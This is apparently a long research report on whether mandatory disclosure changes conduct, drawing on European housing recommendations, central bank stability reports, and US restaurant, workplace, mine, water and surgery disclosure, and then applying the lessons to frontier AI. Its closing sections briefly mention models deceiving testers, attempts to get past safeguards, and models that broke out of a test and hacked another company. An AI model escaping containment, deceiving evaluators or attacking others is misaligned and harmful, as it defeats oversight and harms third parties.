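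The assessors did not grade one request, for binding limits on Finnish mortgages relative to borrowers' incomes. Finland could not introduce these limits because it had not yet changed the law to allow them. The assessors gave the request a weight of zero, so Finland's "fully compliant" grade came entirely from its non-binding limit on debt payments.

Luxembourg skipped non-binding limits because it was working on binding ones, which it introduced in January 2021. Sweden declined to tighten its rules for borrowers. Its supervisor argued, using survey data on individual loans, that most new borrowers could keep paying even if their finances weakened. The assessors agreed, even though the same survey showed that the share of single borrowers who would fall into deficit if they lost their income had tripled in a year.

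The Dutch government said that a lower mortgage limit would make it harder for first-time buyers to buy a home. The assessors replied that the government had not shown the financial system was safe without the change. During the dialogue, Dutch officials stressed that affordability was a priority but did not dispute the assessors' conclusion about financial stability. The two sides mostly disagreed about how much financial risk to accept in return for easier access to housing, which can't be settled by a grade.

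Denmark had monitored its risks well but had not acted on them. At first it gave no answer on tightening limits for borrowers or raising down payments, saying that it had only a caretaker government after an election. Given a last chance to respond, it pointed to falling house prices and to rules it had introduced between 2014 and 2018. The assessors rejected both arguments, because prices fell only after the period under review and the rules predated the recommendation. They reasoned that if those rules had been enough, the effect would already have been visible in 2019. Because Denmark had at least assessed the risks, they graded both failures "materially non-compliant", which scores above the zero given for unexplained inaction.

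The ESRB required governments to respond, and some of the responses were weak. But because it had specified what it wanted and by when, it could say exactly why Denmark's response fell short. A general warning about Danish house prices would have been much harder to follow up.

### Why good grades do not prove that risk fell

Under its regulation, the ESRB can address warnings and recommendations to governments, supervisors and EU bodies, but not to banks or other firms. Many of the authorities it grades also sit on its board or send staff to its assessment teams, so they have to face their colleagues after a poor grade. A private company has no such role in its own assessment, and a change that costs it money may also help its competitors.

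Belgium extended the comply-or-explain approach to private firms. The ESRB had asked for binding mortgage limits, but the Belgian central bank published limits and required lenders to follow them or explain why they had not. Banks and insurers with at least €1 billion in Belgian mortgages file a compliance report each year, which their boards must approve. The share of new loans that were very large relative to the home's value fell substantially, and the ESRB judged that Belgium had met the spirit of its recommendation. However, loans to landlords still exceeded the central bank's tolerance in 2021. The central bank also supervises these firms, which gives them more reason to cooperate than a request from an outsider would.

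The grades also measure what governments did rather than whether the danger receded. The assessors asked only whether changes to tax and housing policy were heading in the right direction, not whether they were sufficient. In early 2022, the ESRB found that housing risks had persisted despite recent measures in five of the six countries, including Luxembourg, which it had just graded fully compliant.

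House prices kept rising in most of the six countries until 2022, sometimes faster than before. The measures may still have helped, because prices might have risen even more without them. Some of the measures weren't meant to hold prices down. The Netherlands, for example, made banks hold more capital against mortgages so that they could survive a fall in prices, and rising prices are weak evidence of whether that worked.

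The authorities also deserve little credit for the slowdown that followed. Annual growth in EU house prices fell from 10.2% in late 2021 to 3.6% a year later, as higher interest rates made mortgages more expensive. The ESRB cautioned against treating the slowdown as evidence that the underlying vulnerabilities had shrunk.

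## Did financial stability reports change behaviour or prevent crises?

No study has convincingly shown that a financial stability report prevented a crisis. Before 2008, central banks named many of the dangers that later brought down banks, but underestimated them and rarely got a strong response. Later research suggests that warnings do more good when the central bank issuing them works closely with other authorities, although that evidence is weaker than it first appears.

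### What central banks saw before 2008

In *Financial Stability Reports* (2010), Wilkinson, Spong and Christensson, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compared what the central banks of Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and Spain published between 2006 and 2009 with what happened. They found that all four banks had identified most of the right risks but underestimated how much damage those risks would cause.

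In 2006, the Bank of England wrote that investors were accepting unusually little reward for risk, that households and companies had borrowed heavily, and that banks depended increasingly on funding from financial markets. All the main risks it listed that year materialised except a disorderly end to large trade imbalances. Its stress tests were more reassuring. Banks could survive a severe scenario for household debt in which the economy shrank by 1.4%, house prices fell by 23%, unemployment rose to 10%, and banks lost £25 billion of income, equal to 16% of their core capital. The Bank cautioned that several risks could occur together, but it mostly tested them one at a time.

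When risky American mortgages started to go bad, the Bank of England concluded that the market for them was too small to threaten the British financial system. In April 2008, it wrote that financial markets had probably overreacted. Six months later, the government took a majority stake in the Royal Bank of Scotland.

The Dutch central bank tested several scenarios, including a 30% fall in house prices over three years. Banks remained profitable in its tests, and most kept more capital than the rules required. In March 2007 the central bank acknowledged that panic and herd behaviour were hard to quantify and that it might be underestimating the danger. By the end of 2008, almost a third of the Dutch banking system was under government control. Spain's central bank noticed that property lending was growing rapidly but ran only a few stress tests, and the banks passed them all. In 2012, after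 Wilkinson and colleagues had published their study, Spain had to ask for European money to rescue its banks.

Sweden's central bank warned in every report from 2006 to 2009 about Swedish banks' loans in the Baltic states. Its governor, Stefan Ingves, said in 2009 that these warnings had been "not sufficiently acted upon".

The four central banks may deserve less credit for foresight than their reports suggest. A report that lists many risks twice a year will probably have mentioned the next crisis somewhere, and Wilkinson and colleagues already knew which risks to look for. The tone of financial stability reports also grew steadily more optimistic after 2000 and was at its most optimistic in early 2006. Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2010) found this in *Macroprudential policy and central bank communication* by using software to grade the language of reports from more than 30 countries.

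Central banks could also disagree about the same danger. Austrian banks owned many of the banks in central and eastern Europe, so Austria's authorities supervised the parent companies while local authorities supervised the subsidiaries. In *Central bank communication on financial stability*, Martin, Nagy Mohácsi and colleagues used a language model to grade 27,100 sentences from the summaries of 319 reports. Before the crisis, Austria's central bank wrote about risks in a much milder tone than the central banks to its east, except Poland's. Once the crisis arrived, its tone became the most alarmed in the group. Martin and colleagues suggest that the Austrian parent banks' higher credit ratings may have contributed to the difference.

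From 2004, Hungary's central bank expressed concern about the rapid growth of household debt, much of it in foreign currencies and so more expensive to repay if the forint fell. Neither the central bank nor the separate banking supervisor had the legal power to restrict these loans, and better forecasting would not have made up for that. In early 2008, they published a recommendation pointing out the risks. Croatia's central bank, by contrast, used capital and liquidity rules to restrain such lending before the crisis, though it did not always emphasise the risk in its publications.

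### Do the reports move markets?

If a report tells investors something new about banks, bank share prices should change when it comes out. Economists test this with an event study, which compares how prices move around publication with how they would normally move. *Have FSRs got news for you?*, by Sowerbutts, Karadotchev and two colleagues, applies this method to the 16 financial stability reports (FSRs) that the Bank of England published between December 2010 and June 2018. Two of the four authors worked at the Bank.

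They could not simply check whether financial shares rose or fell. If financial shares rise by 5% on a day when all other shares rise by 10%, something has held them back. They therefore worked in three steps:

1. They used ordinary days to estimate how financial shares usually move when the wider British stock market moves.
2. For each publication date, they subtracted the predicted change from the actual one. Economists call the remainder the excess return.
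3. They calculated excess returns for randomly chosen days with no report, and checked whether those on publication dates were unusually large in comparison.

Fifteen of the 16 reports fell within the range that covered the middle 90% of ordinary days. The exception was the July 2016 report, which came out shortly after Britain's vote to leave the European Union had upset the usual relationship between banks and other companies. Even if the reports had no effect, one or two of the 16 would probably fall outside the range by chance.

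Born, Ehrmann and Fratzscher (2014), in *Central Bank Communication on Financial Stability*, came to a different conclusion using more than 1,000 reports and speeches by 37 central banks over 14 years. Optimistic reports were followed by unusually high returns on financial shares, and the effect could last. According to Martin and colleagues, an earlier version of the study found that reports moved share prices by more than 1% over the following month. The figure in the 2010 draft was 2%, so the size of the effect depends on how it is measured. Pessimistic reports had no comparable effect, which suggests that investors responded to reassurance but not to warnings.

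The two studies are compatible. Born and colleagues had far more data, so they could detect an effect too small to stand out among 16 reports. They also followed share prices for a month, while Sowerbutts and colleagues looked only at the days around publication and may have missed a slower reaction. But a month also leaves time for many other events to move prices.

Investors may also have learned to predict the Bank of England's decisions. In July 2017, the Bank raised the countercyclical capital buffer to 0.5% and signalled that it would raise it to 1% in November, so the second rise came as little surprise. Sowerbutts and colleagues found some evidence that the Bank often signalled its decisions in advance, but they could not rule out that the reports were too complex for investors to absorb quickly, or that their implications were too diffuse to affect share prices.

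A change in share prices doesn't show that anybody took less risk. The best evidence on behaviour comes from an experiment in *Toothless tiger with claws?* (Beutel, Metiu and Stockerl, 2021), which gave a central bank's warning to a randomly chosen group of people. They thought a financial crisis was more likely than the other participants did, and wanted fewer risky investments. Because the group was random, the warning must have caused the difference. But the participants were individuals, and banks decide how much to lend for other reasons. The researchers also made sure the group received the warning, while most people never see a financial stability report.

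### Why predicting a crisis is not preventing one

Correa, Garud and colleagues (2021) measured the gloom in financial stability reports from 30 countries, published between 2005 and 2017. They drew up a list of words that are positive or negative in this context and calculated

gloom = (negative words − positive words) ÷ total words.

A rise of one percentage point in the score is a big change. Britain's score, for example, ranged from 0.89% in 2014 to 3.45% in the spring of 2008. Martin and colleagues report that a one-point rise was followed by an increase of 29 percentage points in the probability of a banking crisis. Most of this result comes from the 2008 crisis, so it is closer to one successful prediction across many countries than to a long record of good predictions.

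Many central banks also published their gloomiest reports too late to help. *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications* (Londono, Claessens and Correa, 2021) extends the same data for 24 countries. In these data, 16 central banks reached their highest score between the last quarter of 2008 and the second quarter of 2009, after the American investment bank Lehman Brothers had failed in September 2008.

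Even a well-timed prediction would not show that the reports worked. If every warning led banks to cut lending and this always prevented the crisis, no crisis would ever follow a warning, and researchers would find that warnings had no predictive power. If crises do reliably follow warnings, people either ignored the warnings or did too little, although the crises might have been worse without the warnings.

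Čihák and three co-authors looked for a more direct link in *Financial Stability Reports: What Are They Good For?* (2012). They found no clear association between simply publishing a report and financial stability, but countries with better reports tended to have more stable financial systems. Good reports may help, but well-run central banks are also likely to produce both good reports and good supervision. If that explains the association, improving the reports alone might not make the financial system more stable.

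### Does it help to sit on a committee?

Londono and colleagues asked if a warning's effect depends on whether the central bank issuing it sits on a financial stability committee with other agencies. They scored the reports of 24 central banks from 2005 to 2019 and looked at how borrowing had changed a year after each report.

Their main measure of danger was the credit gap, which is how far private borrowing, relative to the size of the economy, exceeds its long-run trend. In simplified form, they estimated

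credit gap a year later = (a + b × committee) × gloom + other factors.

"Committee" equals 1 if the central bank has a seat and 0 if it doesn't. The relationship between gloom and later borrowing is therefore *a* without a seat and *a + b* with one, and *b* is the difference. The other factors were economic growth, inflation, unemployment and fixed differences between countries. The same analysis was repeated for credit growth and for the share of income that borrowers spend on repaying debt.

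The table shows the percentage-point change that followed a report one point gloomier. An asterisk marks results fairly unlikely to arise by chance.

| A year later | No committee seat | Committee seat | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit gap | +3.36 | −0.51 | −3.87* |
| Credit growth | +0.92* | −0.45 | −1.37* |
| Debt repayments as a share of income | +0.27 | +0.06 | −0.21 |

Borrowing tended to increase after a gloomy report where the central bank had no seat on the committee, and barely changed where it had one. Londono and colleagues conclude from this difference that warnings from committee members were more effective. The figures do not show that those warnings reduced borrowing, because the small declines in the middle column could easily be due to chance.

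Londono and colleagues also looked at turning points, when the credit gap peaked and then shrank for at least a year. These are only a rough stand-in for crises, which were too rare to study. The data contain 100 turning points, including nine each in Hong Kong and Singapore but none in Germany. When the central bank had no seat on a financial stability committee, gloomier reports were followed by a higher chance of a turning point. There was no clear relationship when it had a seat, but if the committee could also use policy tools itself, gloomier reports were followed by a lower chance.

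A plausible explanation for the pattern is that warnings from central banks with a seat on the committee led to action. After gloomier reports, countries whose central bank had a seat tended to tighten their macroprudential rules, while other countries left theirs unchanged or loosened them. A central bank without a seat may have to warn forcefully because it has no other way to get supervisors to act.

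### How far the evidence supports cause and effect

Londono and colleagues tested whether the pattern arose because countries with committees also had more transparent central banks, more independent ones or more open financial systems. None of these traits explained it, and in nearly every check the committee seat still made a difference to the credit gap and to credit growth. The difference remained after they accounted for changes in interest rates and macroprudential rules, which they read as a sign that central banks' words mattered as well as policy actions. But committee members can also press supervisors in private, which an index of formal rules would not record.

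Timing is a bigger problem, because most of the committce seats were recent. Sixteen of the 24 central banks had a committee seat at the end of 2019, and ten of those had gained it after Lehman Brothers failed. Much of the evidence on committees therefore comes from the years after the crisis, when many banks and households were cutting their debts and governments were imposing stricter rules on banks. The equation compares each country with itself over time, but it has no term for changes that affected the whole world. Some of the apparent benefit of committees could therefore be due to lower borrowing and stricter rules.

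The evidence on committees with powers of their own is even more limited. Only Austria, Britain and Norway had one, and none of them did before December 2012. The published version of the study, *Financial Stability Governance and Central Bank Communications* (Londono, Claessens and Correa, 2024), nevertheless puts more emphasis on committees with greater powers.

The results may also be less certain than they look. Credit changes slowly, so one quarter's figure is much like the next. Many central banks publish only once or twice a year, so the same report had to be used for several quarters. Researchers usually correct for this by treating all the figures from one country as a group, but Londono and colleagues wrote that 24 countries were too few for that correction.

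Londono and colleagues compared the reports with Reuters articles about each country's financial stability. When the news got worse, the tone of the reports worsened less at central banks with a committee seat than at the others. The researchers suggest that these central banks could stay calm because they had other tools. Sussman (2021), commenting on an earlier draft, found this unlikely because journalists also know what powers a central bank has and would take them into account. He suspected that the central banks feared setting off a crisis and being blamed for it.

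If he is right, the main result could arise even if the reports had no effect. A central bank that tones down its reports reveals less about the state of the financial system, so its reports predict what happens next less well. In the data, that looks the same as a warning that stopped borrowing from growing. Sussman proposed repeating the analysis with the tone of the news instead of the reports. If bad news predicted trouble equally well in both groups of countries, the difference would probably be due to how the central banks wrote, not to the effects of their warnings.

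The study therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its authors draw. Warnings from central banks with a committee seat were more often followed by tighter rules. Hungary's experience before 2008 shows what can happen when nobody has the power to act on a warning. It is unclear whether publishing the warnings added anything to the committees' work.

### Why false alarms are hard to avoid

Because financial crises are rare, even a good forecaster will raise many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that crises occur in 4 of every 100 years. A central bank that warns before three of the four crises and stays quiet in 80 of the 96 calm years will still issue 16 false warnings and only three correct ones. After a few false warnings, bankers may reasonably stop paying attention.

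Waiting for stronger evidence would mean fewer false alarms but more missed crises. A central bank also can't easily tell which of its warnings were false, because if banks heed a warning and no crisis follows, the outcome looks like a false alarm. Martin and colleagues note that this makes successful communication hard to measure, since nobody can observe what would have happened without the warning.

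The European Central Bank's reports have had a negative tone on balance since they began in 2004. Readers therefore can't learn much from the fact that the bank is worried, though they can still learn something from a change in tone. Martin and colleagues think central banks became keener to point out risks because many had failed to do so before 2008. Incentives also favour caution because, as Born and colleagues pointed out in 2010, failures of supervision attract a lot of attention while successes usually go unnoticed.

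Economists often call this the problem of crying wolf. Londono and colleagues use the phrase a little differently, to describe central banks that warned loudly but had no committee seat. The crises they warned of often came, and their main difficulty was getting anyone to act.

### When a warning could start a panic

A warning can also bring about the event it describes. A bank lends most of its depositors' money for years at a time but promises to repay them whenever they ask. If they all ask at once, it has to sell its loans quickly at low prices, and it may fail even though it would have been sound if they had waited. A depositor who expects others to withdraw their money therefore has good reason to withdraw theirs first.

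The economist Alex Cukierman argued in 2009 that central banks should sometimes withhold information because publishing it could start a run. His argument applies mainly when a central bank has private information about problems in part of the financial system. In September 2007, customers queued to withdraw their savings from the British mortgage lender Northern Rock after they learned that it had asked the Bank of England for emergency support. The lender was already in trouble, but the news made its position worse.

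The danger is much smaller for a warning about a slow build-up of household debt, because people can respond by borrowing less over several years and nobody gains by being first. None of the studies above records a run that began with a financial stability report, and Born and colleagues found that share prices usually became less volatile after a report came out.

However, this may be because central banks already hold back when writing about banks. Martin and colleagues found that strong concern dominated what central banks wrote about every major topic except the resilience of banks, where sentences were split roughly evenly between worried, reassuring and unclear. Writing this carefully is less likely to frighten depositors, but it also makes readers less likely to notice when a bank is in trouble.

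## Did public disclosure change companies' conduct in other industries?

Public disclosure changed companies' conduct in several industries. After American law required safety records to be made public, water suppliers broke health standards about a third less often, and mines whose owners had to tell investors about safety had roughly a tenth fewer injuries. But regulators were already checking these firms against fixed standards before disclosure began. And when two states published death rates for heart surgery, some of the sickest patients found it harder to get an operation.

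This evidence is stronger than the evidence on financial stability reports. There are thousands of restaurants, factories and water suppliers, and most of the disclosure rules affected some more than others, so researchers could compare them.

### Restaurant grades and a disputed health benefit

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station aired hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to introduce the window grades described earlier, which took effect in January 1998. Inspectors had been scoring restaurants for years, but diners had not seen the results.

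Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, found that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. Before the cards, a restaurant's score had no effect on its revenue. Afterwards, an A brought in about 5% more revenue than a B. Higher scores could mean cleaner kitchens, but they could also mean more lenient inspectors. To find out which, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for illnesses that people usually catch from food. In 1998, these fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. In its simplest form, their method was a subtraction:

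effect = change in Los Angeles − change elsewhere = −13.3 − 3.2 = −16.5 percentage points.

Economists call this "difference-in-differences". A fuller version, which also took account of digestive illnesses unrelated to food, put the reduction at about 20%.

The subtraction is only valid if illness in Los Angeles would otherwise have followed the same trend as in the rest of the state. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, showed that it would not have. They extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and added illnesses that doctors and laboratories are legally required to report. Southern California, but not Northern California, had just been through one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history. The outbreak apparently came mainly from a single egg ranch and peaked around 1994, so illness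 in Los Angeles was already falling when restaurant grading began.

Neighbouring Orange County did not grade restaurants, yet its reported salmonella rate fell by 41% in 1998, compared with 20% in Los Angeles. Subtracting Orange County's decline from Los Angeles's would make restaurant grades look harmful, which is no more believable. Ho and colleagues also ran the original analysis on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998, and found the same "benefit" there. Once they corrected the comparison, the health effect in Los Angeles disappeared.

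Jin and Leslie (2019) replied that hospital admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the fall was not significant relative to the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the Los Angeles rule might have helped neighbouring counties too. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) answered that such an effect should have started in Los Angeles and spread gradually, since inspectors needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants. The drop instead appeared across the whole region at once, which makes the outbreak a much more likely explanation.

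Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the inspection scores or the revenue, so those findings still stand. But the health result was Jin and Leslie's main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner. Without it, lenient inspectors could again explain the higher scores. The Transparency Policy Project notes that Ho's earlier research found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. Nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited the fall in illness in 61% of the debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

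Later work in San Francisco supports the idea that diners react to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study conducted with the city and the review site Yelp, found that posting the scores online reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A prominent warning on the worst restaurants' pages reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%. Restaurants that received a warning also became less likely to receive a second one.

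### What publicity adds to an inspector

Restaurant grades covered every restaurant that inspectors visited, but the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces workplace safety rules, publicises only bad results. From 2009 its regional offices generally issued a press release when an inspection led to fines above a cutoff of $40,000 or $45,000. One release described a poultry plant in Georgia that lacked guardrails and used flexible cords where it should have had fixed wiring. The local newspaper ran the story the same day.

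Johnson (2020), in *Regulation by Shaming*, used the cutoff to isolate the effect of publicity. A workplace with a $41,000 fine is probably much like one with a $39,000 fine, but OSHA was far more likely to issue a press release about the first. OSHA had not announced the cutoff, so employers could not try to stay just below it. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations, or 1.7 fewer on average, in later inspections of *other* workplaces in the same sector within five kilometres. Serious accidents also became less common. The effect weakened with distance, to about 36% within ten kilometres and 30% within fifty, according to Insurance Journal's *How Shaming Works to Improve Workplace Safety* (2020).

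Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. This figure is less certain than the basic finding, since Johnson's deliberately conservative estimate in a 2017 draft was at least 40. Even the lower number is large for an agency that, together with its state counterparts, inspects less than 1% of American workplaces each year.

Employers near the publicised workplace improved only where unions were strong, according to *Regulation by shaming* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Johnson's explanation is that workers used the bad publicity to demand safer conditions, which they could do only where they had bargaining power. Employers may instead have feared being inspected and fined themselves, but that fear should have led to improvements where unions were weak too. Places with weak unions differ in other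 ways, so the union evidence is less secure than the comparison around the cutoff. Johnson reported in 2022 that the effect was also larger in areas with robust local newspapers.

Johnson's press releases probably told people something new. American mines provide a test of what happens when the information is already public. The Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 financial reform law, required mine owners that file reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to include their safety records in those reports, although anyone could already look the records up elsewhere.

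Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners filed with the SEC with mines whose owners did not. Safety citations and injuries fell at the SEC filers' mines relative to the others. In an earlier version of the study, both decreases were about 11%. Labour productivity fell too, which suggests that the mines gave up some output for safety rather than only changing their paperwork.

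Investors seem to have paid more attention to the records once they appeared in company filings. Another early version, *Can Securities Regulation Solve Social Problems?*, found that companies lost an average of 0.39% of their market value when they disclosed an "imminent danger order", a citation for an immediate threat to miners. But companies that file with the SEC may differ from other mine owners, and something else that affected only them at the time could explain part of the result.

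### Why water suppliers improved although customers could not leave

Most American households cannot choose their water supplier. They can buy bottled water, but drinking accounts for so little of household water use that the supplier's sales would barely fall. If disclosure worked only through lost customers, it should have had almost no effect on water suppliers.

A 1996 law required drinking-water suppliers to report each year on contaminants and any violations of water standards. Those serving at least 10,000 people had to mail the report to customers, while smaller suppliers could use less direct methods. In *The impacts of the "right to know"*, Bennear and Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Before the reports, a large supplier committed a violation about once every two years. The study found that the duty to mail reports reduced violations by 30–44%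 among the larger suppliers. More serious health violations fell by 40–57%, according to *Information Disclosure and Drinking Water Quality*, by the same authors.

A national study confirmed the improvement but explained it differently. The requirement to disclose apparently mattered much more than how many households received the report. Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2022), in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?*, matched similar suppliers on either side of the size limits at which the rules changed. The smallest suppliers, with up to 500 customers, only had to provide the report on request. The next group had to publish it, for instance in a local newspaper, and the larger ones had to mail it. Disclosure reduced health violations by about 33%, and the effect lasted for at least four years. Mailing may have helped a little more, but that result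 depended on the choice of statistical model.

Bennear and Olmstead originally favoured political pressure as the cause, because suppliers already had to report violations to the state and so learned nothing new by writing to customers. But in the national data, suppliers responded to much the same extent whatever their customers' income, race or politics, which is hard to reconcile with pressure from angry residents. Baker and colleagues now think suppliers most likely learned from compiling the report and improved their procedures, although they could not test this directly. Both accounts could be partly right, since a plant's managers may have had all the readings but not acted until somebody had to put a year's worth of them in a public document.

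The suppliers could also have improved their records without improving the water. They could have added more disinfectant, which kills microbes but creates by-products that may cause cancer. Baker and colleagues found no sign of this trade-off. Suppliers could also have chosen when and where to take samples to avoid finding violations, a practice earlier research had observed. Baker and colleagues could not rule this out, because checking would have meant going through paper files for more than 46,000 suppliers. States had also not reported some violations to the national database, which by one official estimate contained only 76% of health violations.

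### When the published figures improve

The Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, is probably the best-known disclosure rule in the United States, and it is harder to judge than any of these. Factories above a certain size must report each year how much of each listed chemical they release, and the government publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by roughly half within about a decade, and supporters of disclosure have often credited the publicity.

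Manufacturers may have made the cuts they promised, but the changed estimates and unlisted chemicals mentioned earlier could also explain part of the fall. Air monitors near the plants could help show which reductions were real.

Disclosure could have caused much or little of the fall in reported chemical releases. Congress tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, and in 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency asked companies to halve their releases of 17 priority chemicals by 1995. Either could have reduced pollution without any publicity. Researchers also had no comparable national figures from before reporting began. Factories across the country had to start reporting at the same time, so there was no obvious comparison group of similar factories that kept their figures private.

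In heart surgery, researchers could study the conduct behind the published figures. New York began publishing hospitals' death rates for coronary bypass operations in December 1990 and added rates for individual surgeons in 1992, the year Pennsylvania also began publishing. Both states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but surgeons can see risks that no database records, so they can still improve their scores by refusing risky patients.

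*Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly patients in these two states with those elsewhere from 1987 to 1994. The study included everyone admitted to hospital with a heart attack, whether or not they later had bypass surgery. Studying only those who had the surgery would have been misleading, because surgeons choose whom to operate on. Hospitals can't easily select heart attack patients, who arrive as emergencies.

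The report cards led to more bypass operations, but all of the increase went to healthier patients. Sicker patients, meaning those who had already been in hospital during the previous year, did worse:

- Their rate of readmission for heart failure rose by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%.
- Their rate of repeat heart attacks rose by about 0.5 points, from a base of 5.5%.
- Their death rate rose by about 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but showed no clear change in another.

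Hospital spending also rose. In a separate survey that Dranove and colleagues cite, 63% of heart surgeons said that, because of the report cards, they had accepted only healthier candidates for bypass surgery.

When Dranove and colleagues repeated the analysis using only bypass patients, outcomes seemed to have improved. Earlier researchers had studied the same kind of group and praised the report cards. Readers of the published death rates would also have wrongly concluded that outcomes had improved.

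One benefit was that more of the sickest heart attack patients went to teaching hospitals, which may be better equipped to treat them. Dranove and colleagues concluded that the report cards did more harm than good, at least in the short run. Their data end in 1994, so they could not tell whether hospitals later improved enough to outweigh the harm. Keeping the scores private might not solve the problem. Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) describes research in which both the selection of patients and the improvement in quality appeared only when the report cards were public.

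### Is mandated disclosure a failure?

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider think cases like heart surgery are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, they argue that compulsory disclosure rarely helps people make better decisions. Most people don't read what they receive, and those who try often can't understand it. Each new notice also leaves people with less attention for the others. Lawmakers keep requiring more disclosure because it costs little and meets little resistance, even where a direct rule would protect people better.

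Ho and colleagues mention a study of nursing-home ratings, which had only a minimal effect in leading patients to choose better homes. They also note that Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who called disclosure a "spectacular failure", once cited the Los Angeles restaurant grades as an example of effective simplification. By 2014 the two had become sceptical of the 20% fall in illness attributed to the grades, and a later re-analysis supported their doubts.

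Fung, Graham and Weil would reply that disclosure fails when it is badly designed. But Ho and colleagues note that Los Angeles was the trio's only evidence for treating restaurant grades as the model, which somewhat weakens this reply too. Ryan Bubb, another law professor, was more cautious in his 2015 review of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's book. The review's title describes the best design for disclosure as still "TBD".

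Ben-Shahar and Schneider's critique mostly concerns documents meant to help an individual choose, such as loan papers, privacy policies and medical consent forms. The water reports and mine-safety records changed companies' conduct, and this did not require most people to read them. A few investors or the company's own managers may have been enough. The critique is therefore a good reason not to rely on ordinary AI users to study a developer's risk report, but it doesn't show that such a report would fail to change the developer's conduct.

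### How the cases compare

| Case | Who could act | How simple the measure was | Was there an enforcer? | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant grades | Diners | Very: A, B or C | Yes, county inspectors | Scores and revenue responded; no reliable evidence of less illness |
| Workplace press releases | Workers, unions, nearby employers | Simple: a fine and a list of violations | Yes, OSHA | 73% fewer violations at similar workplaces within 5 km, and fewer injuries |
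| Mine-safety records | Investors | Fairly: counts of citations and orders | Yes, mine-safety inspectors | About 11% fewer citations and injuries; lower productivity |
| Drinking-water reports | Residents as voters; the supplier's managers | Fairly: violations of set limits | Yes, state and federal regulators | About 33% fewer health violations |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Investors, neighbours, campaigners, managers | Fairly: pounds released, but not how dangerous they were | For reporting; the inventory itself set no limits on releases | Reported releases roughly halved; cause disputed |
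| Heart-surgery report cards | Patients, referring doctors, surgeons | Simple to read, hard to calculate fairly | The report cards set no pass mark | Healthier patients chosen for surgery; worse results for the sickest |

The four cases with an enforcer and a fixed standard also have the clearest evidence of improvement. This may be partly because, to measure the effect of publication, researchers need reliable records from before it began, and such records usually exist because a regulator was already collecting them. Disclosure could also work in unregulated industries, but there is much less good evidence from them.

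### What carries over to frontier AI

The water suppliers' example is encouraging for AI because they improved even though their customers could not switch suppliers. If compiling reports caused the improvement, AI developers could benefit in the same way. They might learn less than a small water company did, since they already employ many specialists to study their models.

Frontier AI also gets far more press coverage than poultry plants do, and the scarcity of AI researchers gives them some of the bargaining power that mattered in Johnson's study. But factory workers were demanding protection from injuries they might suffer themselves, and strong unions helped them act together. AI researchers are hardly more at risk from a catastrophe than anyone else, and a well-paid employee acting alone has much to lose.

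The mine-safety study suggests that it may be worth repeating public information where influential readers will see it. A test result on page 150 of a system card is already public, but few investors will have read it. Putting it in a financial filing could make a difference if investors expected the danger to cost the company money. Mine accidents clearly cost companies money, through closures and compensation, but a model that slightly increases the chance of a pandemic may not affect its developer's share price.

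Frontier AI mostly lacks an outsider who measures every company in the same way against an agreed standard. An OSHA inspector decides whether a guardrail is missing, and a manager at a nearby company who reads about it knows what to check and how to fix it. AI developers usually choose their own tests and judge for themselves whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If one of them reports that its model deceives testers, its rivals may have no reliable fix to copy, and they have less reason to fear being inspected next.

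Violations of safety rules are common enough for a change to show up within a few years. The worst harms from AI may never happen, or may happen only once, so researchers would have to count something more frequent, such as successful attempts to get around a model's safeguards. A developer could then improve the published number by choosing which models and tests to include, the same kind of problem that affected the surgeons' scores. The heart-attack study avoided this problem because hospitals had little control over which patients were included. The closest equivalent for AI would be a rule covering every sufficiently capable model a developer runs, including those it never sells.

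Even an honest score could mislead if it left out something important. Phillip Leslie warned against applying the lesson of the restaurant grades everywhere (Stanford Graduate School of Business, 2005). Leslie's example was health insurers, whose customers want different things. One grade would not suit everyone, and insurers might work towards it even if it measured the wrong things. A general-purpose model has even more varied uses than a health plan, and a single safety grade would hide whether the danger lay in biology, hacking or loss of control.

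Most of the successes came from compulsory disclosure. Maricopa County, Arizona, by contrast, let restaurants choose at the start of each inspection whether to receive a letter grade. *Incomplete Disclosure* found that the better A restaurants tended to decline, apparently because they felt no need to prove themselves, while weaker A and stronger B restaurants used their grades to stand out. Diners therefore could not safely assume that a restaurant without a grade was dirty. Readers would have the same difficulty interpreting an AI developer's decision not to publish.

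## What must frontier AI developers report by law?

Three American states and the European Union have passed laws that require frontier AI developers to report on severe risks. California's law took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027. The states require large developers to publish a safety framework, and a report with each new model. They also require regular confidential reports to officials on the risks of internal deployment. None of these laws requires a regular public report on risks across the whole company, like the ones Anthropic publishes voluntarily. California's reporting requirement also did not cover the best-known accident so far, in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked another AI company.

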